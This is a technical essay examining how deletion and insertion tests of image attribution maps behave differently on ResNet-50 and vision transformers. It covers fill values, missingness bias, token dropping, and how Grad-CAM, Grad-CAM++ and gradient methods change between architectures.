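Few researchers dispute the first step. In *Fourier Feature Attribution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use signal processing to argue that setting a pixel to zero adds a pulse to the image, so a test meant to remove a signal adds one. They conclude that deletion tests suit Fourier components (the waves that sum to the image) better than pixels. This mathematical argument is weak, since zeroing a pixel and zeroing a wave both subtract one component of the image. The second step, whether the network saw similar images in training, is what matters.

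### Two models and one correct map

A toy case shows what the fourth step does to the scores. Four patches carry 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of the evidence for a class. Model A outputs the evidence that is left. Model B outputs the same amount multiplied by the share of the picture that is left, so it also reacts to the fill. The correct map ranks the patches by their evidence. Deletion then takes model A through outputs of 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and model B through 1, 0.45, 0.15, 0.025 and 0. With the same fill value in both tests, the scores are:

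| Order of patches | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct map, deletion | 0.375 | 0.281 |
| Correct map, insertion | 0.625 | 0.406 |
| Random order, either test | 0.500 | 0.344 |

The map is exactly right for both models, yet it looks better on B by deletion and better on A by insertion.

Random Direction IG, the near-random method in the ImageNet benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues, shows the same pattern. Both of its scores are higher on ViT-Base than on ResNet-50, with the deletion score slightly more than double, so ViT-Base corresponds to model A. The gap between the two scores is nearly the same on both models (0.067 on ResNet-50, 0.071 on ViT-Base), so nearly all of the difference between the models comes from both scores being higher on ViT-Base by about the same amount.

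Higher confidence on intact pictures would also raise both curves, but the difference in confidence between the models would have to be very large. For confidence alone to double the deletion score, ResNet-50's average probability on intact pictures it classifies correctly would have to be below 0.49, even if ViT-Base's were 1. This remains possible because some training recipes do lower confidence that far.

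Dividing the correct map's deletion score by the random-order score still gives different results for the two toy models, 0.75 on A and 0.82 on B. The error is now reversed, so A looks better explained instead of B.

### Black patches on ResNet-50 and the early transformers

The evidence for the third step comes mainly from two early experiments on vision transformers. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided each image into a 14 × 14 grid, set randomly chosen patches to zero, and measured accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, averaged over five runs. With half the patches removed, ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of the images correctly, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, still classified 70% correctly. The larger DeiT-B classified 37% correctly with 90% of the patches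 removed.

They also compared the features that each network passes to its final classifier, before and after the removal. For the transformers this is the class token. The correlations between the two were:

| Network | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| ViT-L | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| T2T-24 (another early transformer) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

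An image that is far out-of-distribution for ResNet-50 may be much less so for a transformer. Swin, which has no class token, also withstood pixel removal better than ResNet-50, so the class token isn't essential to this robustness. RegNetY, a stronger convolutional network, did somewhat better than ResNet-50 but behaved much like other convolutional networks.

Low accuracy on a half-black picture could still come from the missing content rather than the black fill. Another experiment by Naseer and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the fill. They shrank each picture to 128 × 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 × 224 canvas. The whole scene was still visible, but two thirds of the input was black. ResNet-50 classified 5.4% of the pictures correctly and DeiT-S 62.9%. Shrinking also removes detail and makes objects smaller, so the fill may not account for the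 whole gap.

DeiT was trained with heavy data augmentation, which could instead explain its tolerance. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, reduced this problem by training a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S themselves with the same basic augmentation (random crops and horizontal flips). They then removed 16 × 16 patches from 10,000 validation images in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. They used a ResNet-50 saliency map to set the order for both networks, so both lost the same regions.

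Once half of a picture was black, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. These are reasonable labels for a grid of black squares, so they show missingness bias directly, with the output depending on the fill. The ResNet changed its predictions quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. With a quarter of the picture removed, its new predictions were already far from the original class in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. The ViT-S mostly kept its prediction or moved to a related class.

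Jain and colleagues found much the same when they used VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-18 as the convolutional networks, and when they filled patches with the mean colour or random colours. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. However, blurring also removes less information, and they could still roughly recognise the subject of a completely blurred picture.

The bias also affects how attribution maps are evaluated. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps, removed the highest-scored patches and counted how often the prediction changed. They tested each network with four maps: its own, one from a second network of the same design trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On ViT-S, removing patches according to the network's own map changed predictions fastest, and using the second ViT-S's map came next. Using the ResNet's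 map or the random map changed few predictions. On ResNet-50, all four maps, including the random one, changed predictions at about the same rate.

The ResNet's LIME maps may be poor, because LIME has to fill in image regions to make them. When LIME used eight different fill colours, the maps' top regions agreed barely more than those of random maps. But the test must also be at fault, because a ResNet-50 trained on images with black patches did separate the four maps, and its own map scored best.

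This failure is more extreme than any in the ImageNet benchmark, where deletion scores on ResNet-50 separate some methods. The details of a test evidently affect results a great deal, even on one architecture.

### Dropping tokens instead of painting them

In their main comparison, Jain and colleagues painted patches black for the ResNet but removed them without any fill for the ViT.

A vision transformer can leave out removed patches entirely because its blocks operate on a set of tokens. The tester has the network convert the full image into tokens, then discards the tokens for the removed patches before the first attention block. The remaining tokens keep their original position encodings, and each row of attention weights sums to one over fewer tokens. A convolutional network has no equivalent step because its filters slide over a full grid.

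Ordinary deletion tests paint over pixels for both architectures, so the more relevant result comes from a side experiment in which Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the ViT-S instead of dropping their tokens. The ViT still showed much less missingness bias than the ResNet, though more than it did with dropped tokens. Part of the ViT's advantage in this study therefore comes from the network itself, and part comes from dropping tokens, which only the transformer allows.

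The example pictures in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) show the same contrast. ResNet-50 assigns masked images to plausible but wrong categories, while ViTs classify them correctly once the masked tokens are removed. The paper claims that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias, a stronger claim than the large reduction found in earlier experiments. A standard ViT is trained only on complete sets of tokens, so a set of 60 is also unfamiliar to it, though apparently harmless.

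Token dropping can only remove whole tokens, so Jain and colleagues dropped a token whenever a mask touched any part of it. When patches didn't fit the token grid, or when the masks were irregular superpixels, the ViT lost a slightly larger area than the ResNet. A benchmark that drops tokens on the ViT but paints over patches on the ResNet also runs a different test on each model.

### Tolerance differs within one architecture

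A later experiment indicates that convolutional networks can cope with missing patches, despite ResNet-50's 0.1% accuracy. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) measured how reliable a filled picture is for a given network with the random-order score, computed on superpixels. A high score means that the network can still use what remains of the picture.

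Blücher and colleagues compared the standard ResNet-50 with one that had the same architecture but a newer training procedure. With mean-colour fill, the standard network's score was low, as expected for such artificial-looking pictures. The newer network confidently predicted the correct class even when most of the picture was missing, which they attribute to its elaborate augmentation.

Across their experiments, the random-order score varied as follows with each choice, measured as an average interquartile range:

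| Choice | Variation in random-order score |
|---|---|
| Fill value | 0.188 |
| Number of superpixels | 0.074 |
| Network | 0.055 |
| Shape of superpixels | 0.037 |

The choice of fill made more than three times as much difference as the choice of network. The figure of 0.055 is rough because the study has only three networks, the two ResNets and a ViT. It is also an average over fills, and the two ResNets differ much more on some fills than on others.

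Recent work finds the same kind of variation among transformers. *Growing to See* (2026) compares ways of pretraining ViT-L. When half of the input is masked at random, the model trained with one scheme keeps about 75% of its clean accuracy, while the baseline keeps about 52%. In one family of these models, the scheme with the best clean accuracy was not the most tolerant of masking. *CODI* (2026) reports that a change to self-supervised training makes a ViT more robust to missing patches, with the largest gain when most patches are removed at random. Neither study compares a transformer with a convolutional network.

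*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) makes that comparison. Its transformers substantially outperformed its convolutional networks under dispersed occlusion, such as grids and rain, but its other experiments suggest that the training method is also a cause. The old gap therefore remains, but it's no longer safe to assume its size for any particular pair of models.

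ConvNeXt would be a good test of how much the architecture explains the difference in level between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base. It is a convolutional network from 2022 that adopts many design and training choices from transformers, including layer normalisation and GELU. If a ConvNeXt and a ViT with the same training had similar random-order scores, the architecture would explain little of the difference. The experiments by Naseer, Jain and Blücher and their colleagues don't include ConvNeXt.

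### Aligned patches and scattered pixels

The 2021 and 2022 experiments mostly removed 16 × 16 pixel squares aligned with the grid that ViT-B/16 and ViT-S/16 use to divide an image. Deletion tests often remove individual pixels instead, which changes a network's input in a different way.

Removing two aligned patches takes out 512 pixels and changes two of the 196 tokens. The other 194 enter the first attention block exactly as before. Removing the same number of pixels at random, about 1% of the picture, is another matter. A patch has 256 pixels, so the chance that it loses none is 0.99 to the power 256, or about 8%. The test therefore alters around 181 tokens. The same calculation for the first layer of each network gives:

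| First-layer outputs that change | Two aligned patches | 1% of pixels, scattered |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (196 tokens) | 1% | 92% |
| ResNet-50 (7 × 7 filters, step 2) | 2% | 39% |
| VGG16 (3 × 3 filters) | 1% | 9% |

These counts include every output that changes, however slightly, so they don't measure damage. When the removed pixels are scattered, an altered token loses only about three of its 256 pixels on average, while removing an aligned patch erases all 256. Whether slightly altering many tokens does more harm than erasing two depends on how strongly the learned weights respond to isolated missing pixels.

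Naseer and colleagues varied the masks to test whether their result depended on the masks lining up with the model's patch grid. The transformers did best when the side of the removed squares was a multiple of the model's patch size, so alignment helps them. But they also outperformed ResNet-50 when the squares were unrelated to the model's grid, when the mask was shifted off the grid, and when the removed pixels were scattered individually. Shifting the mask lowered ViT-L's accuracy considerably. At 50% removal, accuracy was generally lower for single pixels than for patches.

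When images were divided into only a 4 × 4 grid, the gap between the transformers and the convolutional networks narrowed considerably. Naseer and colleagues think that squares this large hide the whole object from both. Jain and colleagues also found less missingness bias on ResNet-50 with very large patches, which suggests that fewer artificial edges may be part of the reason.

The effect of the fill also depends on the size of the masked segments. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring removed segments. Painting each segment with its own mean colour hid less from the classifier than painting all segments one colour, and the difference grew as the segments became smaller. This is because small segments are nearly uniform in colour, so filling each with its mean leaves a coarse copy of the picture.

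### The fill value decides which map is best

The fill affects how far the curves fall. Picard and colleagues argue that it also determines which attribution method scores best, even in a linear model, where the output is the sum of each pixel value $x_i$ times its weight $w_i$.

In a linear model, setting pixel i to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so the best deletion order runs from the largest product to the smallest. Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, ranks pixels this way, as do Integrated Gradients with a black reference, Occlusion with a black square and RISE. The plain gradient ranks by $w_i$ alone and can get the order wrong. A black fill therefore favours the first four methods, whether or not they are more faithful.

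Their second proposition is that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when the fill adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel. This doesn't follow from their definitions. Such noise averages 0.5, so adding it changes the output by $+0.5\,w_i$ on average. The lowest deletion score therefore comes from adding noise to the pixels with the smallest weights first, which is the exact reverse of the gradient's order. The noise fills in their experiments also replace the pixel instead of adding to it.

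The general claim survives the error. If the test replaces pixel i with any value $b_i$, the output falls by

$$\Delta_i = w_i\,(x_i - b_i)$$

and the best order depends on $b_i$. Take one pixel with value 0.9 and weight 1, and another with value 0.6 and weight 2. With black fill the drops are 0.9 and 1.2, so the second pixel should go first. With mid-grey fill ($b_i = 0.5$) they are 0.4 and 0.2, so the first should. Gradient × Input puts the second pixel first in both cases. It is right under one fill and wrong under the other, for the same model and the same picture. The method that always wins in a linear model is Integrated Gradients with the fill value as its reference image.

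Picard and colleagues ranked attribution methods under 11 fill values on a ResNet-50, using 14,000 maps, and under nine on a ViT with 16-pixel patches, using 6,000 maps. The deletion ranking changed a great deal with the fill value on both networks. The insertion ranking was much steadier on the ResNet-50 and slightly unstable on the ViT. They present the rankings as charts and give no single number for how much less stable the insertion ranking was on the ViT.

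The insertion ranking is steadier but not necessarily more trustworthy. At each step of both tests, Picard and colleagues measured how far the network's features for the filled picture were from those of the nearest training picture. About 80% of the insertion score came from strongly out-of-distribution pictures, while about 80% of the deletion score came from pictures that were still mostly in-distribution.

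The shapes of the curves help explain this. A good deletion curve drops early, so most of the area under it comes from the early steps, when the picture is closest to intact. On toy model A, the first two of the four steps account for 83% of the area under the correct map's deletion curve. A good insertion curve rises early, so the area under it includes steps where much of the picture is still fill.

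Picard and colleagues suggest that the map that gets the picture out of this unfamiliar state in the fewest steps then scores highest on insertion, whatever the fill. That could explain why the ranking is stable on ResNet-50. It would also fit the less stable ranking on the ViT. If the ViT handles partial pictures better, this shared effect is weaker and the differences between fills show more. Picard and colleagues themselves attribute the ViT result to its architecture and augmentation, but they tested neither.

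None of the fills tested removed information well while keeping the picture in-distribution. Some even produced a confident class prediction when given to ResNet-50 on their own. A generative model can fill the gap with natural-looking content, but it may restore the evidence that was removed. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a deletion test will remove the snow first and the generative model will paint in more snow.

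Their own solution is a fill computed separately for each network, an image optimised to bring the features before the final layer to zero. It gave a better compromise than the fixed fills. In a comparison across architectures, however, ResNet-50 and ViT would receive different fill images. That may be fairer than giving both the same black fill, but the two networks would no longer be tested on the same input.

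### Combining two removal orders

Blücher and colleagues try to cancel the effect of the fill instead of finding a better one. They run one test that removes the most influential regions first and another that removes the least influential first. The two tests can disagree completely. With regions from random training images as the fill, Integrated Gradients ranks first of three methods when the most influential regions are removed first, and last when the least influential are removed first. With fill from a diffusion model, which generates plausible image content, its two rankings are reversed.

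Their symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first. With a single fill value, this equals the insertion score minus the deletion score. The random-order curve runs between the two, and any effect that shifts both curves equally cancels out. Blücher and colleagues report that SRG gives consistent rankings across 40 combinations of fill and segmentation.

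Picard and colleagues repeated the experiment on a ResNet-50 with 12 methods and ten fills, and found that the SRG ranking still changed with the fill. They think this didn't show up in the original experiment because its fills removed too little information. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original fills included the mean colour, which badly disrupted the standard ResNet-50.

The linear model gives a better reason to accept the objection. In that model, ranking pixels by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ is best under both removal orders, so the best map under SRG also depends on the fill $b_i$. Subtraction removes a shift that all maps share, but it can't change which pixels matter most for a given $b_i$.

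SRG also doesn't make score levels comparable between networks. In the toy case, the correct map has an SRG of 0.25 on model A and 0.125 on model B, because model B's response to the fill shrinks both curves and therefore the difference between them.

### Why tolerance alone doesn't account for the rankings

Suppose one network tolerates removed pixels better than another, to the same degree for every attribution map. If one map has a lower deletion curve than another at every step on the first network, it also does on the second, because the difference in tolerance scales both curves equally.

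The one exception is when tolerance depends on how much of the picture is gone, as it does in model B. This changes the weight of early and late steps, so two maps whose curves cross can swap places. In the toy case, the map with removal order 1, 4, 3, 2 has a deletion score of 0.475 on model A, and the map with order 3, 1, 2, 4 has 0.450, so the second is better. On model B they score 0.319 and 0.331, so the first is better. The gaps are small, and such swaps should mostly affect methods whose scores were already close. They are unlikely to explain Grad-CAM's move from last place on ResNet-50 to fourth on ViT-Base in the deletion ranking.

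Uniform tolerance also doesn't explain two results on the ImageNet benchmark. It would give all 11 methods higher insertion scores on the more tolerant network, but four have lower scores there. It would also make the scores more spread out on that network, as they are on model A, but they are more spread out on ResNet-50.

This explanation can account for a substantial reordering of methods only if the harm done by the fill depends on the shape of the holes, this dependence differs between networks, and each method tends to produce holes of a certain shape. Suppose a quarter of the pixels are removed using a compact map, leaving 0.4 of the evidence, and the same number using a scattered map, leaving 0.5. A network that responds only to evidence outputs 0.4 and 0.5, so the compact map scores better, since a lower output means more evidence was removed. Another network also multiplies its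 output by 0.9 for compact holes and by 0.5 for scattered ones, giving 0.36 and 0.25. The scattered map now scores better, although it found less of the evidence.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) supports the first part of this premise. It attributes the falling output in such tests partly to lost information and partly to isolated masked pixels, and leaves open how the two interact. The second part has some support from tests whose masks were unrelated to attribution maps. In those tests, the gap between architectures was narrower with very large squares, and CLIP transformers had an advantage under dispersed occlusion.

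The benchmark scores fit fairly well with the premise that smooth maps gain insertion score by restoring connected regions, and that they gain more on ResNet-50 than on ViT-Base. Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and IG + SmoothGrad have the three best insertion scores on ResNet-50, and their maps are smoother than those of most other gradient methods. All three score lower on ViT-Base. The only other method that does is Guided Backpropagation, which is identical to the plain gradient on that model.

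Two results don't fit this explanation. Occlusion also produces blocky maps, yet its insertion score is higher on ViT-Base. Grad-CAM's deletion score is lower on ViT-Base, though the network's greater tolerance of removed pixels should have raised it, if by less than the other methods' scores. Either ViT-Base is less tolerant of compact holes than ResNet-50, or Grad-CAM's map or the evidence it should highlight is different on the transformer. The masking experiments give no reason to believe the first explanation.

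A control experiment could separate the effect of the holes' shape from the effect of the image content they remove. For each image, the tester would delete pixels in the order given by the same method's map for an unrelated image. The holes would have the method's typical shape but would fall in largely uninformative places. If the methods ranked much the same as with the correct maps, and that ranking differed between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, the rankings would mostly reflect how each network reacts to the holes.

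## Why one method is a different computation on each architecture

Grad-CAM's deletion score was the worst of 11 methods on ResNet-50 but the fourth best on ViT-Base. Neither tolerance of missing pixels nor the shape of the holes explains this well. A more direct explanation may be that Grad-CAM is a different calculation on each network, because the same formula is applied to different quantities.

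Occlusion, RISE and LIME run identically on convolutional networks and vision transformers because they need only the network's outputs. Integrated Gradients needs gradients, but on either network its scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the reference image. Methods that alter the backward pass, read a particular layer or need a rule for each type of layer depend much more on the network's design.

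### Guided Backpropagation without ReLU

Guided Backpropagation is the clearest example. It differs from the plain gradient only at each ReLU, where it also blocks negative gradients. Software usually does this by finding the ReLU layers and replacing their backward step.

Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient at ReLU layers, but a standard ViT uses GELU layers instead. If the software finds no ReLU to modify, it returns the plain gradient labeled as guided backpropagation. The scores from Kowsar and colleagues fit this explanation. On ViT-Base, the two methods match to three decimals on both tests, while on ResNet-50 guided backpropagation does better. The GELU explanation is an inference from the matching scores, but it is hard to think of another reason for two different methods to agree so closely.

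The same study's average ranks for the transformer seem to contradict the claim that Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient give identical maps on a model without ReLU layers. The two methods' ranks differ most on microscopy images (4.06 for Guided Backpropagation and 6.17 for the plain gradient). However, the medical results probably come from MedViT, whose convolution blocks may contain ReLU layers, where the two methods compute different things. On ImageNet the ranks are much closer, at 6.67 and 7.00. Two of the six measures behind those ranks use random noise, so even identical maps could get slightly different ranks.

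Extending the rule to GELU would mean designing a new method. The derivative of GELU is Φ(z) + zφ(z), where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. At z = −1 it equals −0.083, so a positive gradient becomes negative when it is propagated back through the GELU, which can't happen at a ReLU. Someone adapting the method would have to decide whether to remove negative gradients before this step, after it, or both. They would also have to decide how to handle attention and layer normalisation, where gradients change sign without passing through an activation function.

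The drop in Guided Backpropagation's insertion rank from fifth to joint ninth doesn't measure how well the guided rule explains transformers, because the benchmark almost certainly never applied the rule to ViT-Base.

### Grad-CAM and its target layer

Grad-CAM does run on a ViT, but with a different relation to the class score. On ResNet-50 the usual target layer is the last grid of feature maps. The network averages each map over its Z positions and applies one linear layer, so with weights $w_k$ and bias b the class score is

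$$F_c = b + \sum_k w_k \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient of the class score $F_c$ is $w_k/Z$ at every position of map k, so Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging it over positions. Before the final ReLU, the 49 cells of the Grad-CAM map add up to $F_c - b$, so the map divides the class score, excluding the bias $b$, exactly among them.

Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all positions, and this already fails on VGG16. VGG16's fully connected layers have a separate weight for every position, so activation in the same channel can raise the class score on the left side of the image and lower it on the right. If the gradients are +1 in the left half and −1 in the right half, their average is zero and the channel disappears from the map.

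On a ViT with a class token, the same choice of layer gives no map. The classifier uses only the class token from the last block, so the gradient of the class score with respect to the patch tokens leaving that block is zero, and so are all the channel weights. Nishankar and colleagues therefore target the layer normalisation at the entrance to the last block, where the patch tokens can still affect the class token through that block's attention. This is the standard choice in pytorch-grad-cam, the software library they use. For the other networks in their benchmark, which have no class token, they use the final grid.

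That last round of attention changes what Grad-CAM computes. Take a single attention head, and let $x_i$ be the token of patch i at the target layer, $a_i$ the attention weight from the class token to it, and $v_i = W_V x_i$ its value. The head's output for the class token is $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$. With g the gradient of the class score with respect to o, q the class token's query and $W_K$ the matrix that produces the keys,

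$$\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial x_i} = a_i\, W_V^\top g \;+\; \frac{a_i\; g^\top (v_i - o)}{\sqrt{d}}\; W_K^\top q$$

Both terms contain $a_i$, so the gradient is large at patches with a high attention weight and small elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all patches and applies the same channel weights to every patch, which discards each patch's attention weight.

Suppose only two patches matter, and they have the same value $v$ but attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the first contributes nine times as much to the output as the second. The second term of the gradient vanishes because $v_i = o$, and the averaged channel weights are $0.5\,W_V^\top g$. Grad-CAM therefore gives both patches the same score, $0.5\,g^\top v$. On ResNet-50, the same formula would have returned each position's actual share of the output.

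ResNet-50's last feature maps come out of a ReLU and are never negative, so only channels with positive weights for the class can raise a cell's score. In a ViT, layer normalisation produces negative and positive values in similar amounts, so a patch can also score highly because it has negative activations in channels with negative weights.

Grad-CAM can still work well on a transformer. It had the best insertion score of all 11 methods on ViT-Base, which also shows that Kowsar and colleagues did not use a layer that gives blank maps. They suggest that Grad-CAM benefits there because attention has already brought information from the whole picture into every token. This mixing could equally hurt Grad-CAM, since a token that contains information from elsewhere no longer represents its own patch. Nishankar and colleagues found some sign of this problem on EfficientViT, which replaces softmax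 attention with a linear form that needs less computation. Over 20 pictures, the strength of its final features varied about half as much across positions as on Swin-B (coefficients of variation of 0.29 and 0.56). With the larger EfficientViT, Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the object's box on only 55% of pictures, less often than a random point would.

The size of the grid also affects the order in which a deletion test removes pixels. Each cell covers 1,024 pixels, or 2% of the picture, on a 7 × 7 grid, and 256 pixels on a 14 × 14 grid. If the decisive detail is 16 pixels wide, a test using the coarser map also removes much of the area around it. Smoothly enlarging the map to the size of the picture gives every pixel its own score, so removal usually starts near the centre of the highest-scoring cell and spreads outwards. The order within a cell is therefore set by the interpolation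 rather than the network.

Coarse cells are more of a disadvantage in deletion than in insertion, where restoring the surroundings of a detail may help the network recognise it. A finer grid might therefore explain Grad-CAM's better deletion rank on ViT-Base, but Kowsar and colleagues report the patch size inconsistently. With 16-pixel patches, Grad-CAM had four times as many cells on ViT-Base as on ResNet-50, whereas with 32-pixel patches both grids were 7 × 7 and grid size cannot explain the better rank.

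### The dispute over Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of the gradients with a weighted sum. Nishankar and colleagues found it highly unstable on some transformers. They measured how much each map changed under small disturbances of 100 pictures:

| Network | Grad-CAM, median | Grad-CAM++, median | Grad-CAM++, worst picture | Blank or constant Grad-CAM++ maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
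| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 | 2.03 | 523 | 12 |
| Swin-B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.7 | 0 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.25 | 0.77 | 11.5 | 78 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 23,000 | 16 |

Their explanation starts from the weight that Grad-CAM++ gives to position (i, j) of feature map k:

$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 F_c/(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}{2\,\partial^2 F_c/(\partial A^k_{ij})^2 + \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\;\partial^3 F_c/(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}$$

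They argue that when every token can affect every other, the sum in the denominator has many terms of both signs and can cancel the first term. The denominator then comes close to zero and the weight becomes very large. When attention is limited to local windows, the sum has few terms and the weight stays moderate.

The comparison with Swin-B can't establish this, because Swin-B differs from ViT-B/16 in target layer as well as type of attention. The target lies before the last attention step on ViT-B/16, but after all of them on Swin-B, where only averaging and a linear layer follow, as on ResNet-50. The gradient from the class score therefore reaches the target on Swin-B without passing through any attention.

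This also means that the formula can't have been computed as written. On Swin-B and ResNet-50 the class score is linear in the target activations, so its second and third derivatives are zero and the weight is 0/0. Implementations avoid this with a shortcut from the original derivation of the method, which passes the score through an exponential and ignores the score's own higher derivatives. Only powers of the first derivative $g_{ij} = \partial F_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ remain. With $S_k$ for the sum of all activations in map k, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the weight becomes

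$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + S_k\, g_{ij}}$$

Grad-CAM++ weights each channel $k$ by the sum of its positive gradients, each multiplied by a coefficient $1/(2 + S_k g)$, where $g$ is the gradient at that position and $S_k$ is the sum of the channel's activations. After a ReLU, $S_k$ can't be negative, and since only positive gradients count, the denominator is always at least 2. On a transformer layer with signed activations, $S_k$ can be negative and the denominator can pass through zero.

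Signed activations can make the weights unstable when the gradient is concentrated on a few patches, but not when it is spread evenly. Suppose a channel has a mean activation of −0.5 over 196 patches, so its activations sum to $S_k$ = −98, and its total gradient is 0.04. If the gradient is spread evenly over all the patches, the weight at each is 0.505. If it is split between two patches, with 0.02 on each, the weight at each of them is 25. Raising those two gradients by 1% increases the weight to 49, and raising them by 3% instead changes it to −53.

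Attention therefore matters on ViT-B/16, but not in the way Nishankar and colleagues describe. One softmax lies between the target layer and the class score and can concentrate the gradient on a few patches. On Swin-B, the gradient is the same at every position in a channel, so the denominator usually stays near 2 even though the activations are signed.

Other results in the table also count against attention density as the cause:

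- Swin-B's last grid is 7 × 7, and a standard Swin at this resolution uses windows of 7 × 7 tokens. In the last stage, one window covers the entire picture, so its attention there is as global as the ViT's.
- PVT-v2 shrinks the grid of keys and values before attention but still allows every position to draw on the whole picture. Grad-CAM++ is as stable there as Grad-CAM.
- EfficientViT-B1 mixes information globally too, and its median is lower for Grad-CAM++ than for Grad-CAM, despite one catastrophic picture.

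The result on MaxViT-S is hard to explain by the target layer alone, because 78 of the 100 Grad-CAM++ maps were constant even though the target layer comes after all attention. Signed activations could explain this. When the denominators are positive, Grad-CAM++ gives no channel a negative weight. If the weighted activations still sum to a negative number at every position, the final ReLU sets the whole map to zero. This can't happen on ResNet-50, where neither the weights nor the activations are negative.

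Moving the target layer on Swin-B to the input of its last block would show how much of the instability comes from the choice of layer. Setting negative activations to zero on ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S would test how much the sign matters. Nishankar and colleagues ran neither test, but they did show that the software matters even for plain Grad-CAM. Its mean instability on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 with the library and 0.27 with their own short reimplementation.

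### Noise and grid patterns in gradients

Plain gradients exist on every network, so here the definition carries over unchanged. What the gradient means does not, and Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, give a decomposition that makes the difference clear. They write each layer as a linear operation that depends on its own input, F(X) = L(X)X + B. In attention, for example, L(X) contains the attention weights, which depend on the tokens they multiply. By the product rule, the derivative has two parts:

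$$D_X F = L(X) + \big(D_X L(X)(\cdot)\big)X$$

The first part, called the effective transformation, is what the layer did to this input. The second is how the layer's operation would change if the input changed slightly.

If the input is a single number x instead of an image, the function is f(x) = w(x)·x, where w(x) is the weight applied to that input. If w(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(100x), the weight always stays within 1% of 1. The derivative is w(x) + x cos(100x), which swings between about 0 and 2 near x = 1. The network therefore multiplies neighbouring inputs by almost the same weight, but its gradient contains noise about as large as the weight itself.

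In a ResNet or VGG with ReLU, the variation term in the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient equals the network's effective transformation. Each ReLU multiplies its input by 0 or 1, and tiny changes to the input alter neither this factor nor the pixel that max pooling selects. Batch normalisation is constant after training. The gradient is still not smooth, because a slightly larger change flips some of the ReLUs. Kowsar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that gradients in deep ReLU networks come to resemble white noise. In a transformer, softmax, layer normalisation and GELU all add variation terms to the gradient.

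For softmax, the variation term is the second term in the attention gradient above, which measures how the output would change if patch i received slightly more attention. Layer normalisation has a stronger effect. Doubling every entry of a token leaves the normalised token unchanged: (4, 2, 0) and (8, 4, 0) both become (1.22, 0, −1.22). Because scaling the token doesn't change the output, the products of its entries and their gradients add up to zero. A standard ViT applies layer normalisation just before its classifier, with no residual connection around it, so Gradient × Input at that layer's input adds up to zero whatever the class score is.

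The first layer of ViT-B/16 adds a visible pattern to gradient maps. It turns each patch into a token with a single matrix, equivalent to a 16 × 16 filter moved in steps of 16 pixels. Each pixel belongs to one patch, and its gradient depends on its position within that patch. Because all patches share the matrix, its structure repeats across the map every 16 pixels, with a break at each patch border. Wróbel and colleagues attribute the grid patterns in ViT maps to this step and to how attention routes information.

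ResNet-50 produces finer patterns for a related reason. Its first filters are 7 × 7 and move in steps of two pixels, so each filter covers a pixel 9, 12 or 16 times, depending on whether the pixel's row and column are odd or even. Where the network later halves its grid, the residual connections use 1 × 1 filters that also move in steps of two, so they read one position in four and pass no gradient to the other three. VGG16 moves all its filters one pixel at a time and shrinks its grid by max pooling. Pooling also sends the gradient to one position in four, but which one depends on the image, so it creates no fixed grid. Plain gradient maps from two convolutional networks can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to what either network has learned.

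Nishankar and colleagues tested stability in single runs over 1,000 pictures, with lower scores meaning greater stability. The plain gradient scored 0.77 on ResNet-50, 1.24 on Swin-B and 2.69 on ViT-B/16. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path, had much closer scores on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 (0.89 and 1.11).

The most extreme value in that test came from VarGrad, which computes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the picture. It scored 73.5 on Swin-B and 0.86 on PVT-v2. Nishankar and colleagues observe that a few pictures with extreme variance dominate the mean. This is a more likely explanation than their suggestion that noise pushes tokens across the borders of Swin's attention windows, because noise changes the values of pixels but not their positions, so every token stays in its window.

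### Repairing the gradient

SmoothGrad is the oldest remedy, and it seems to work on transformers too. In the same test, it lowered the plain gradient's instability from 0.77 to 0.24 on ResNet-50 and from 2.69 to 0.70 on ViT-B/16, a slightly larger proportional drop on the transformer. This is further evidence against Kowsar and colleagues' warning that averaging over noise destabilises attention gradients. But SmoothGrad averages the variation terms along with everything else, and noise added to the pixels doesn't move the patch grid.

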